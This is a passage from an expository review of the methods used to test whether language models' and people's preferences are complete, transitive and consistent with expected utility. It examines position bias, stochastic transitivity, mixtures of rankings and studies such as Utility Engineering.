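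Later experiments tested completeness directly. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let subjects postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost, and concluded that the subjects' preferences were significantly incomplete. Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people leave gambles unranked and tied their payments to the preferences they reported. About 40% of the subjects left some gambles unranked, though infrequently.

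Forcing a choice also seems to create inconsistency. Nielsen and Rigotti found more inconsistent choices when people had to choose. *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency*, by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, reports experiments with real goods in which one group had to choose and another could pay a little to defer. The choices the second group made were more consistent by several measures. A forced format can therefore guarantee completeness while making a chooser's preferences look less transitive than if it could decline the hard cases.

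Researchers have let language models avoid a choice without penalty. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds two answers to a set of moral dilemmas: "Equal", for actions that are equally valid or invalid, and "Depends", for cases where the model cannot decide. These roughly correspond to a tie and a gap. The paper excludes both answers from its rankings and reports their frequency separately as a measure of neutrality. This is better than inventing a preference, but the rankings then cover only the pairs the model decided. If models resemble the people in the deferral experiments, they will be most consistent on those pairs, so a coherence score from such data means little without the abstention rate.

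Models also don't always abstain when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a description of someone's preferences and work out what follows from it. When the description left a question about bundles of goods open, two models never or almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", even when the description was rewritten in ordinary language. They got every matched question right when the description did settle the answer, so they could do the task but didn't notice when information was missing. These questions concern someone else's preferences, and a model might treat its own differently. But if a model rarely says "can't decide" when that is the only correct answer, then not saying it about kayaks and horses is weak evidence that the model ranks them.

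### When options on two menus are the same

If a horse offered against a kayak and a horse offered against $10 count as different options, no set of answers can form a cycle. This rule would turn the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* into 249,500 options, each appearing in exactly one comparison.

The opposite rule, which never lets the alternatives matter, also goes wrong. In 1993 Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who takes an apple from a fruit basket if it holds two, but takes nothing if it holds one, because taking the last apple would be rude. The guest isn't confused, but these choices violate a standard consistency condition, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. Sen called such choices menu-dependent, and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something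 outside them, such as what the chooser is trying to do.

John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, a guest who takes an apple from a basket of two but leaves the last one is consistent, because taking the last apple is ruder and someone can reasonably care about rudeness. If the guest took an apple only when the basket held an odd number of them, the rule would count the outcomes as the same, and the guest's choices would be inconsistent.

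The objection to Broome's rule is that applying it requires a value judgement about which preferences are rational. Transitivity was supposed to be a purely formal condition that a chooser with any tastes could meet. Under the rule, two observers with the same data can disagree about whether it contains a cycle because they disagree about whether rudeness matters. Broome accepts this consequence and uses it to argue against philosophers who hold that preferences must be consistent but are otherwise beyond rational criticism.

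In experiments on AI systems, the rule is sometimes easy to apply. It's hard to see what could make a horse labelled "A" better than the same horse labelled "B". The rule is harder to apply to the self-driving car dilemmas in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which ask "Which person should be sacrificed?" Sacrificing a jogger to save a child and sacrificing the same jogger to save a bank robber might reasonably count as different acts, and an observer who treats them as the same may find cycles that a moral philosopher would not. Mazeika and colleagues face less of this problem because their prompt asks about states of the world rather than what the model does. In either case, researchers can keep the test from becoming empty by writing down which differences will count before they see the answers.

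### A model that always answers "A"

An observer who has decided that order and labels don't matter must still decide how to treat a model that responds to them. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so they count a model that always answers "A" as indifferent. They justify this by arguing that models have learned to use a fixed letter to show indifference when the prompt doesn't allow them to say so.

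In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. In both orders, it picks the car over $1,000 and picks $10,000 over the car. When the sum is $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders. The group also finds that, across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict held-out choices much better than those fitted without the averaging.

Both findings fit the indifference account, but GPT-4o may instead slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and have a stronger tendency to answer "A". As in the example, the tendency would then determine the answer when the options are close in value, but not when one is clearly better. Averaging would improve the predictions on this account too, because it removes the tendency's effect from the data. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by trying more amounts. A chooser who prefers more money to less, and whose preferences are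 transitive, can be indifferent between the car and only one exact sum. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 and also at $3,500, at least one of these results could not be due to indifference.

Wang and colleagues treat the tendency as a separate quantity. They randomise the order of the options and fit

log-odds of choosing the first option = u(first) − u(second) + α

where u is the utility of a task and α is the advantage of being listed first, which is negative if the model favours the second place. Suppose that u(x) − u(y) is 1 and α is 3. The model chooses x about 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average of the two frequencies is 55%, which corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.2 if the observer ignores the position effect. The fit with α recovers the true gap of 1. So averaging frequencies preserves the direction of the preference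 here but makes it look much weaker.

Fitting this term assumes that α is the same for every pair in the dataset, but α does differ across datasets. Wang and colleagues express it in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. Mistral Large favours the second option by 244 points when it chooses between questions to answer, and the first option by 716 points when it chooses between workplace tasks. Llama 3.3 70B has the largest effect, favouring the first option on workplace tasks by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to one. Models that reason before answering have smaller effects, averaging 94 points on the questions and 101 on the workplace tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for models that don't.

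The two groups also disagree about whether a position effect is a failure of coherence. Under averaging, a model that always answers "A" ranks everything equal, and that ranking is both complete and transitive. In the other design, which randomizes task order, the same model would produce a cycle in one triple out of four. Wang and colleagues remove position effects from their utilities but leave them in their count of cycles, arguing that intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This matters to their claim that capable models are more coherent. When they exclude models with strong position effects, the correlation between capability and cycles weakens from −0.67 to −0.60 for the questions. For the workplace tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining models is only −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

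Swapping the options doesn't show whether a model that favours the first one is responding to its position or its label, because the first option is always labelled "A". *Multiple latent orderings* separates the two by asking about each pair in both orders, under several wordings, and with random identifiers instead of fixed letters.

Surveys show that such details can have large effects. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 opinion questions, reversing the order of the answer scale and changing whether the model replied with a number or the answer's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of people in different countries.

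### Six diagnostics on twelve models

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests for several of these problems separately. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between financial portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Each model had to reply with a single letter. Seven have public weights, so the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers.

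| Diagnostic | What the model faces | What a perfect score requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any menu of two portfolios | All the probability is on "A" and "B" | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio under both labels | "A" and "B" are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and less risk than the other | The better one is more likely | 1.000 for every model |
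| Transitivity | Three portfolios, two at a time | The third choice agrees with the first two | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | A portfolio that changes in steps from worse to better than a fixed one | The odds pass through even | 1.000 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Two portfolios, then the same two plus one worse than both | The odds between the original two stay the same | 0.122 to 0.920 |

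The completeness score measures how far a model keeps to the options on the menu, which Buchanan and Foster acknowledge is a change from the usual completeness condition. A model that chose between "A" and "B" at random would score 1, while a model that tried to answer "neither" would score lower. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest, at 0.758, with about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

No model violated monotonicity by favouring a portfolio with a lower return and more risk. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The transitivity score counts only triples in which the first two choices imply an answer to the third, so a model guessing at random would score 0.5. The test is somewhat easier than this baseline suggests, because in a third of the comparisons in the triples, one portfolio has both a higher return and less risk.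 Continuity is easier still, because the researchers choose the two ends of each series so that the model already ranks one above the fixed portfolio and the other below it.

The models did worst when the two options were identical. A model that answers "A" 99% of the time when both labels describe the same portfolio has a reflexivity score of 0.02, and nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Prompt wording greatly changed some models' scores. Ministral 3 scored 0.088 with the standard prompt and 0.725 when the same information appeared in a compact table, while Gemma 2 fell from 0.797 to 0.173 when the researchers replaced a few words with synonyms. Monotonicity stayed at 1.000 throughout.

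Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the original two. A score of 0.5 on this diagnostic means that the odds rose or fell by a factor of three, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means a factor of about fifteen. Broome's rule doesn't justify treating the original portfolios as different options here, because the presence of a bad portfolio that nobody has to take is no reason to value them differently. The order of preference was fairly stable and mainly its strength changed, which is a bigger problem for estimating exchange rates between outcomes than for ranking them. Experiments that never show more than two options can't detect these changes.

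A model that gave every option the same probability would get a perfect score on both of these diagnostics, so a high score is not always a good sign. Llama 3.1 8B scores best on both and also responds least to the portfolios. An extra percentage point of expected return, with the risk term held fixed, moves its log-odds by about 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4, which has the worst scores. Some of the difference in stability therefore comes from how strongly each model responds to the options at all.

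Buchanan and Foster also counted how often the seven open models picked the same position in both orders. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of cases where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own fitted utility. They conclude that the bias is not uniform, but a constant bias towards one position would produce the same pattern, because it would decide only the choices where the model's preference was weaker than the bias.

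Whether Qwen 3 8B favoured the first or second option depended on the menus. It favoured the first by 0.30 in log-odds on a set chosen to make the estimates precise, but the second by 0.97 on menus drawn at random from the same range of portfolios. An α fitted to either set would be wrong for the other. Asking the model to reason aloud didn't remove the effect either. Three of the four models tested this way favoured the first option much more strongly, and the fourth, Qwen 3 8B, switched to favouring the second.

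Their own correction doesn't assume a constant α. For each pair, they average the log-odds of choosing a given portfolio when it comes first with the log-odds when it comes second. The push cancels if it is the same size in both orders of that pair, even if it differs between pairs. But the method needs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If a model answers "A" ten times out of ten in both orders, the observed log-odds are infinite in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether the model is indifferent or has a preference too weak to overcome the push.

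## Treating inconsistency as noise

Suppose a language model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time, even after researchers have averaged out the effects of order and labels. No ranking fits these choices, and a Bradley-Terry model can only treat the conflict as chance. Its best fit gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, because it has to reproduce each option's total number of wins. Each option wins 90% of the time against one rival and 10% against the other, which gives the same total as winning half the time against both.

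Comparing the predicted 50% with the observed 90% shows that this fit has failed. A Thurstone fit that gives each option its own variance does slightly better. If C's utility varies enormously and the other two hardly vary, the fit can match A's 90% against B while predicting about 50% for the two pairs that include C. But it can't produce the cycle, because in a Thurstone model the option with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

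The failure is harder to see in the accuracy score that Mazeika and colleagues use, which counts how many majority choices the fitted utilities get right. The ranking A, B, C gets two of the three right, so 67% is the baseline for a perfect cycle. The score is also sensitive to small changes in the choice rates. If A beat B 91% of the time instead of 90%, the Bradley-Terry fit would rank them A, C, B and get one majority choice right. At 89%, it would rank them B, C, A and get two right.

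With more options, cycles can almost disappear from the usual statistics. Suppose 30 outcomes fall into ten groups of three, and a model always prefers outcomes in higher groups to those in lower ones but has a cycle within each group. Every outcome then belongs to a cycle. Yet the best ranking matches 425 of the 435 pairwise preferences, or 97.7%, and only 10 of the 4,060 possible triples are cycles, or 0.25%. Mazeika and colleagues report cycles in under 1% of triples for the largest models. Their sampling favours pairs with similar utilities, so it would include pairs within groups unusually often and lower the accuracy somewhat, but they check for cycles in random triples.

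The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far a set of choices is from a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of someone who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with a single exception. Reversing that one choice would always produce a perfect ranking, but the number of cycles depends on which choice it is. The choices contain one cycle if the person prefers 0 to 2, and 100 cycles if the person prefers 0 to 101, one for each number in between.

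### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity extends transitivity to people whose choices vary. If someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, the weak form requires them to choose A over C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to win at least half the time against C.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two other frequencies.
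- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of them.

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 50% of the time under weak stochastic transitivity, 70% under moderate, and 80% under strong. Experimenters only have estimates of these frequencies, and a small error can move a triple from one category to another. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how a worm chooses between smells, deals with this by redrawing each triple 10,000 times from its estimated averages and errors and reporting how often it falls into each category.

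Strong stochastic transitivity holds in any model where the choice frequency depends only on the gap between two fixed utilities and rises with that gap. This is because, if A is above B and B is above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. Bradley-Terry models and Thurstone models with equal variances have this property. More generally, it holds whenever the noise in each option's utility is an independent draw from the same distribution.

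The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* lets the variances differ, and so it doesn't imply strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A is a concert ticket whose appeal depends heavily on the chooser's mood, B is $20 and C is $10. Their average utilities are 1.1, 1 and 0, and their standard deviations are 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The formula for the Thurstone model then gives

A over B: Φ(0.1 / 3.00) = 51%

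B over C: Φ(1 / 0.14) = almost 100%

A over C: Φ(1.1 / 3.00) = 64%

Strong stochastic transitivity would require the chooser to pick the ticket over $10 almost every time. The chooser picks it only 64% of the time, even though the average utilities rank the options A, B, C. Someone who violates strong stochastic transitivity may therefore still have a single ranking, with noisier utilities for some options than for others.

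The unequal-variance model does imply the moderate form. The square roots in the Thurstone formula behave like distances, in that the one for A and C is never larger than the other two added together. The utility gap between A and C is exactly the sum of the other two gaps. The ratio of utility gap to square root for A and C therefore can't be less than the smaller of the ratios for the other two pairs, so A must be chosen over C at least as often as the favored option is chosen in the less decisive of those pairs.

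With three options, the model's three averages and three variances can reproduce any choice frequencies that satisfy the moderate form by even a small margin, so a perfect fit to a single triple establishes almost nothing beyond that condition. The model becomes more restrictive as the number of options grows, because each option's average and variance have to account for how often it is chosen over every other option.

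### When the ranking itself changes

A chooser can also produce a cycle by following different rankings on different occasions. In another example from Regenwetter and colleagues, an adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer of two meeting places offered by her graduate student, Jim. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni centre (A), library (B), coffee shop (C) on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. A is therefore nearer than B on two of the three days, B is nearer than C on two, and C is nearer than A on two. Jim finds that she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 20 times out of 30, and suspects that her preferences are irrational.

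The adviser's choices violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although each choice follows a transitive ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues describe such choosers with a mixture model, in which the chooser draws a ranking at random on each occasion, with fixed probabilities, and picks the option ranked higher.

A mixture can't produce every pattern. The student's friend Bob has an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. If this adviser followed a ranking on each occasion, A would be behind B at most 10% of the time and B behind C at most 10%. A would then be ahead of both on at least 80% of occasions, so 70% is too low. The general condition, which researchers call the triangle inequality, is

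P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

and it must hold however the three options are labelled. For Bob's adviser the left side is 1.1. The condition also limits how strong a cycle can be. If all three frequencies in the cycle are equal, they can't exceed two thirds, so no mixture of rankings explains the 90% cycle.

The conditions can give opposite verdicts on the same choices:

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
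|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 10% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 67%, 67%, 33% (Jim's adviser) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 90%, 90%, 70% (Bob's adviser) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 51%, 100%, 64% (concert ticket) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 76%, 76%, 92% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Three frequencies picked at random between 0 and 1 would pass the weak test three times out of four and the mixture test two times out of three. For up to five options, frequencies fit some mixture of rankings exactly when they satisfy all the triangle inequalities. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing things, who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. Their choices were unstable but consistent with a changing ranking.

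A mixture of rankings is itself a random utility model in the broad sense, so calling it an alternative to random utility is misleading. Suppose Jim's adviser has a utility of 3 for the nearest place, 2 for the next and 1 for the farthest. Her choices then maximise a utility that varies from day to day, and each place has an average utility of 2. With independent noise and equal averages, she would choose each place in a pair half the time, but her utilities for the three places change together, which produces the two-thirds cycle. The testable part of a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model is therefore what it assumes about the noise.

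### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these descriptions fits people. In 1969 Amos Tversky published an experiment with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. From one gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Tversky expected some people's preferences to form a cycle, because they would ignore the small difference in probability between adjacent gambles and take the larger prize, but notice the difference between the first gamble and the last and take the better chance.

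Tversky selected participants who had shown signs of intransitive preferences in a first session. Each chose between all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with unrelated choices in between. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. Some participants violated it in the way he had predicted, and for many years researchers cited the result as evidence that human preferences can be intransitive.

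Regenwetter and colleagues object that the majority rule treats a person as having one fixed preference for each pair and counts every minority choice as an error. When people split their choices almost evenly, the rule implies that they make errors nearly half the time. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti had defended transitivity in a similar way in 1993, explaining apparent cycles as random mistakes, but their estimated error rates exceeded 25% in some cases. If an analysis allows that many errors, people's choices would have to be very strange to count as evidence against transitivity.

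Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequalities to reanalyse Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, many designed to provoke intransitive choices. Their test allows a person's ranking of the options to change but assumes they make no errors in choosing. They found violations only about as often as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance, and concluded that the evidence for intransitive preferences was weak.

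In his reply, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) contrasts their assumption of a fresh random ranking for every choice with his own, under which a person has one true set of preferences throughout a block of trials and sometimes makes errors in reporting it. The difference matters because choice frequencies don't show which answers occurred together. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half the blocks, and has the reverse cycle in the other half. The person's preferences are intransitive in every block, but an experimenter who looks only at frequencies would miss this, because the person chooses each option 50% of the time overall and passes every test in the table above.

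To separate errors from changes of preference, experimenters can ask the same question twice within a block. If a person makes errors on 10% of choices, the two answers will differ 18% of the time. The experimenter can then work out how many cycles errors alone would cause. At that error rate, someone with a transitive ranking would still produce a cycle in 9% of triples, so the experimenter needs to know the error rate before treating a few cycles as evidence of intransitive preferences.

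The two sides disagree more about method than about Tversky's finding. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, lists later experiments from both sides that failed to reproduce his pattern, and notes that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced the original data. But the criterion researchers choose still determines how they classify individuals. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) re-examined a study in which researchers used their own numerical index to identify intransitive people, then looked for neural signs of intransitivity. They argue that no model of choice supports the index, and reclassify the participants by weak stochastic transitivity and by the mixture of rankings.

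Experimenters can't use Birnbaum's method on language models that answer each question in a separate conversation. Nothing in one conversation affects the next, so there are no blocks in which a preference could stay fixed. Putting all the questions in one conversation would create a block, but the model could then read its earlier answers and copy them.

### The noise in a language model's answer

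When a language model answers with a single token, all the randomness comes from the final pick among the scored tokens. Asking the same question in a new conversation gives the same scores and another random pick, so a change of mood can't explain why the model answered "A" yesterday and "B" today. But a model that reasons before answering may write different reasoning each time, which can change the scores for its final answer.

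A random utility model always fits such answers exactly on a single menu, and the proof in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows what noise it needs. Let z(A) and z(B) be the scores of the two answers, and let T be the temperature. Add noise to each score to get

U(A) = z(A) + T × e(A)

U(B) = z(B) + T × e(B)

where e(A) and e(B) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve. The probability that U(A) is higher is therefore

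P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z(A) − z(B)) / T))

which is the same probability that the language model gives "A" when only the two letters compete. If A's score is 1 point higher, the model chooses it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at a temperature of 0.5, and 62% at a temperature of 2. The same argument works for any number of tokens.

The equivalence holds even for the 90% cycle. In each of the three prompts, the winning letter's score is about 2.2 points higher than the loser's, and a random utility model with a gap of 2.2 fits that prompt perfectly. The choices contradict each other only if an observer assumes that option A has the same utility when offered against B as when offered against C. Buchanan and Foster likewise say that the ranking within one prompt is "transitive by construction", because the scores are numbers in a list, so only a comparison across prompts can test transitivity.

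This gives "noise" two meanings, which a fit to sampled answers combines. One is the randomness in picking an answer, which the user controls through the temperature. The other is the amount by which an option's apparent utility changes from prompt to prompt, which would exist even without sampling. Researchers can separate the two in models with public weights by reading the scores directly. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models and tried to explain the score gaps between portfolios with a utility function based on return and risk. After they averaged over both orders, the function explained 88.6% to 97.7% of the variation, depending on the model. They note that the remainder can't be sampling noise, since the scores are fixed for a given prompt. It must come from features of the portfolios or prompts that the utility function leaves out.

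Temperature also affects some tests of transitivity more than others. Changing it moves all the choice frequencies towards 50% or away from it, but never changes which of two frequencies is larger or moves one across 50%. For single-token answers to fixed prompts, whether each of the three forms of stochastic transitivity holds therefore doesn't depend on temperature, but the result of the mixture test can. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. At 0.5 those frequencies become 80%, which no mixture of rankings can produce, and at 2 they become 59%, which many mixtures can. So whether an observer can describe a model as switching between transitive rankings may depend on temperature, which has nothing to do with the model's preferences.

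In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 open models at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people, including three of Tversky's, and read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. They also varied how the prompt wrote the probabilities and prizes, and in some runs showed the model its ten most recent choices. They report substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many models, and some of these violations partly resemble the human pattern. Several of the models are older or very small, with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and the study leaves out closed commercial models.

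Song and colleagues' conditions include weak stochastic transitivity, the mixture of rankings, and two new ones for confident choosers. The new conditions require that if A beats B and B beats C at least 75% of the time (or at least 90%), then A beats C at least that often. Song and colleagues present them as progressively more demanding than the weak form, but a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, violates the weak form and passes both new conditions, because none of its frequencies reaches 75%. A model that passes the new conditions may therefore still have no ranking of the options it chooses between less confidently.

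### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask whether noise around a single ranking can explain language models' inconsistencies. They gave seven open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, four tasks of 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. The last two tasks have correct answers. All 1,225 pairs in each task appeared in both orders and under four wordings, two of which gave the model a role such as a professional comedian.

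The researchers tested the single-ranking hypothesis by simulation. They calculated each item's average win rate against all the others, then fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never decreases. From this curve they simulated 1,000 sets of answers, with as many comparisons per pair as in the real data, and measured how far each set fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If the real data fall short by much more than the simulated sets do, that counts against the hypothesis.

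They rejected it in nearly all cases. To check that the inconsistencies didn't come from pooling different prompts, they repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order. Their table covers 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and every test was significant at the 5% level. However, the inconsistencies differ greatly in size. For OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car task, the median excess shortfall was 0.092, meaning that the frequency of choosing A over C was on average about nine percentage points further below the required level than in the simulations. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the median was only 0.0002.

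The test rejects only a single ranking in which the noise has the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the concert ticket is a counterexample. The unequal-variance model in *Utility Engineering* could therefore be true of a system that fails this test. Even with equal noise, the test is approximate, because the argument for using win rates in place of utilities assumes that the utilities are close together. That assumption is doubtful when a model nearly always picks the larger of two cities. This is a reason to be more cautious about the smallest excesses than about the largest.

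Some of the evidence also counts against unequal variances. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This is a majority cycle, which no Thurstone model can produce. But it is one triple out of 19,600, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Testing all the triples for violations of moderate stochastic transitivity would show how common violations are. The table's "MST" column measures a different condition, which concerns products of choice frequencies, although "MST" usually stands for moderate stochastic transitivity.

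Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistencies as a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the chooser picks one ranking at random and then either flips a coin or follows a Bradley-Terry model based on that ranking. They summarise each fit by an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The fit to the human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas has three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. The ranking with the most weight favours children and pregnant women, while the second favours doctors and executives at their expense. Several rankings are to be expected because the human data combine many people's answers.

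Among the language models, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. The highest value, for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the self-driving car task, is close to the limit of five, and the method was less reliable at recovering five rankings from simulated data. Four of the 28 fits had convergence problems, so their estimates may not be stable.

Eight of the 28 fits found only one ranking, even though the test had rejected a single ranking with equal noise for the same data. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the mixture fit gave all the weight to one ranking even though the excess shortfall of 0.077 was the fifth largest in the table. Something other than a second ranking must explain the inconsistency there, and an obvious candidate is that some items are noisier than others.

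The city task suggests the same explanation. Denver is the 19th largest American city. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, which together had 41% of the weight, placed it third, and the ranking with the most weight placed it 41st. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, against 5.7% for the whole task. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion about particular items. A single ranking in which Denver's position is very uncertain would describe much of it, without implying that the model has several conflicting views about cities in general.

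The evidence for mixtures is stronger on held-out data. The researchers divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from a fit to the other four. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a Bradley-Terry model with one ranking, with or without coin flips. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and self-driving cars, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The extra rankings therefore capture a real pattern in the choices in some tasks. But Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items. They also didn't compare the mixture with the model Mazeika and colleagues used, a single ranking that gives each item its own variance.

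## Testing expected utility without assuming it

Knowing how a chooser ranks outcomes doesn't tell us how it would weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. Researchers need cardinal utilities to test expected utility theory's claim about this, but the best-known way of getting them assumes the theory.

### The standard gamble

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions, they can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. As Buchak explains, the preferences fix everything about this function except its zero point and unit. In their usual modern form, the conditions are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could offset them. Independence requires that if someone prefers L to M, they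 also prefer a coin toss between L and any third lottery N to a coin toss between M and N, and the same goes for any other odds.

The theorem provides a way to measure utilities called the standard gamble, which gave the kayak its utility of 0.7 earlier. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If a chooser is indifferent between some outcome B and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, B gets a utility of 0.6. This doesn't test the theory, because any percentage would fit it equally well. If the chooser had been indifferent at 20% instead, B would simply have a utility of 0.2.

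The theory can be tested by offering a choice between a 50% chance of B and a 30% chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise in both cases. The earlier answer fixed B's value at 0.6, so the first lottery should be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as the second. A clear preference for either lottery contradicts the theory. This prediction relies on independence. If B and the 60% lottery are equally good, swapping one for the other inside a 50% chance should make no difference, and a 50% chance of a 60% chance is a 30% chance. Some experimental methods for pricing lotteries assume that this swap makes no difference.

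### The lottery test in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues instead get their cardinal scale from the noise in a model's choices. In their lottery test, they offer the model options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, and use its choices to fit a utility to each lottery. They compare each lottery's utility with the average of the fitted utilities of its outcomes. The mean difference is smaller for larger models, and they conclude that larger models come closer to the expected utility property.

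The test isn't circular, because the fitting program treats a lottery as one more item on the list. Nothing forces the utility of an even chance of $100 or $0 to lie halfway between the utilities of $100 and $0. But the test does assume that the utility scale derived from choice noise is the one on which, according to expected utility theory, a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The two scales can differ.

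Suppose a model maximises expected utility perfectly when noise is averaged out, but distinguishes options near the bottom of the scale more reliably than options near the top. Its choice frequencies might then depend on differences between the square roots of its utilities, and the fit would recover the square roots:

| Option | True utility | Fitted utility | Prediction from fitted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
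| Worst outcome | 0 | 0 | |
| 25% chance of the best, otherwise the worst | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% chance of the best, otherwise the worst | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Best outcome | 1 | 1 | |

The 50% lottery has a fitted utility of 0.71 where the test predicts 0.50, so a perfect expected-utility maximiser appears to violate the theory. Squaring the fitted utilities would remove the discrepancy while preserving their order, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that preferences determine a utility function only up to changes that preserve order. A fairer test would check whether any single change of this kind makes all the lotteries fit the theory.

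The problem affects failures of the test more than passes. If the fitted utilities ranked all the lotteries correctly, and each lottery's utility exactly equalled the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, the chooser would be ranking those lotteries by an expected utility, however the utilities were obtained. In practice researchers have only the size of the error, which depends on the utility scale. The error could be smaller in larger models because they come closer to expected utility, or because the noise in their choices is more even across the scale.

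*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* openly states a similar assumption. It treats a model's token scores as a linear function of cardinal utility, with the same slope for every prompt. All twelve models were estimated to be risk averse. A weaker assumption is enough to show this, since a model that picks the safer of two portfolios with equal expected returns is risk averse on any scale. The paper also cites a 2018 result by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester on a problem with fitting risk aversion from noisy choices. With some common utility functions, the utility gap between two lotteries shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows, so an extremely cautious chooser would look nearly indifferent. The same choice frequency could then indicate either mild or extreme caution. Buchanan and Foster use a utility function that avoids this problem.

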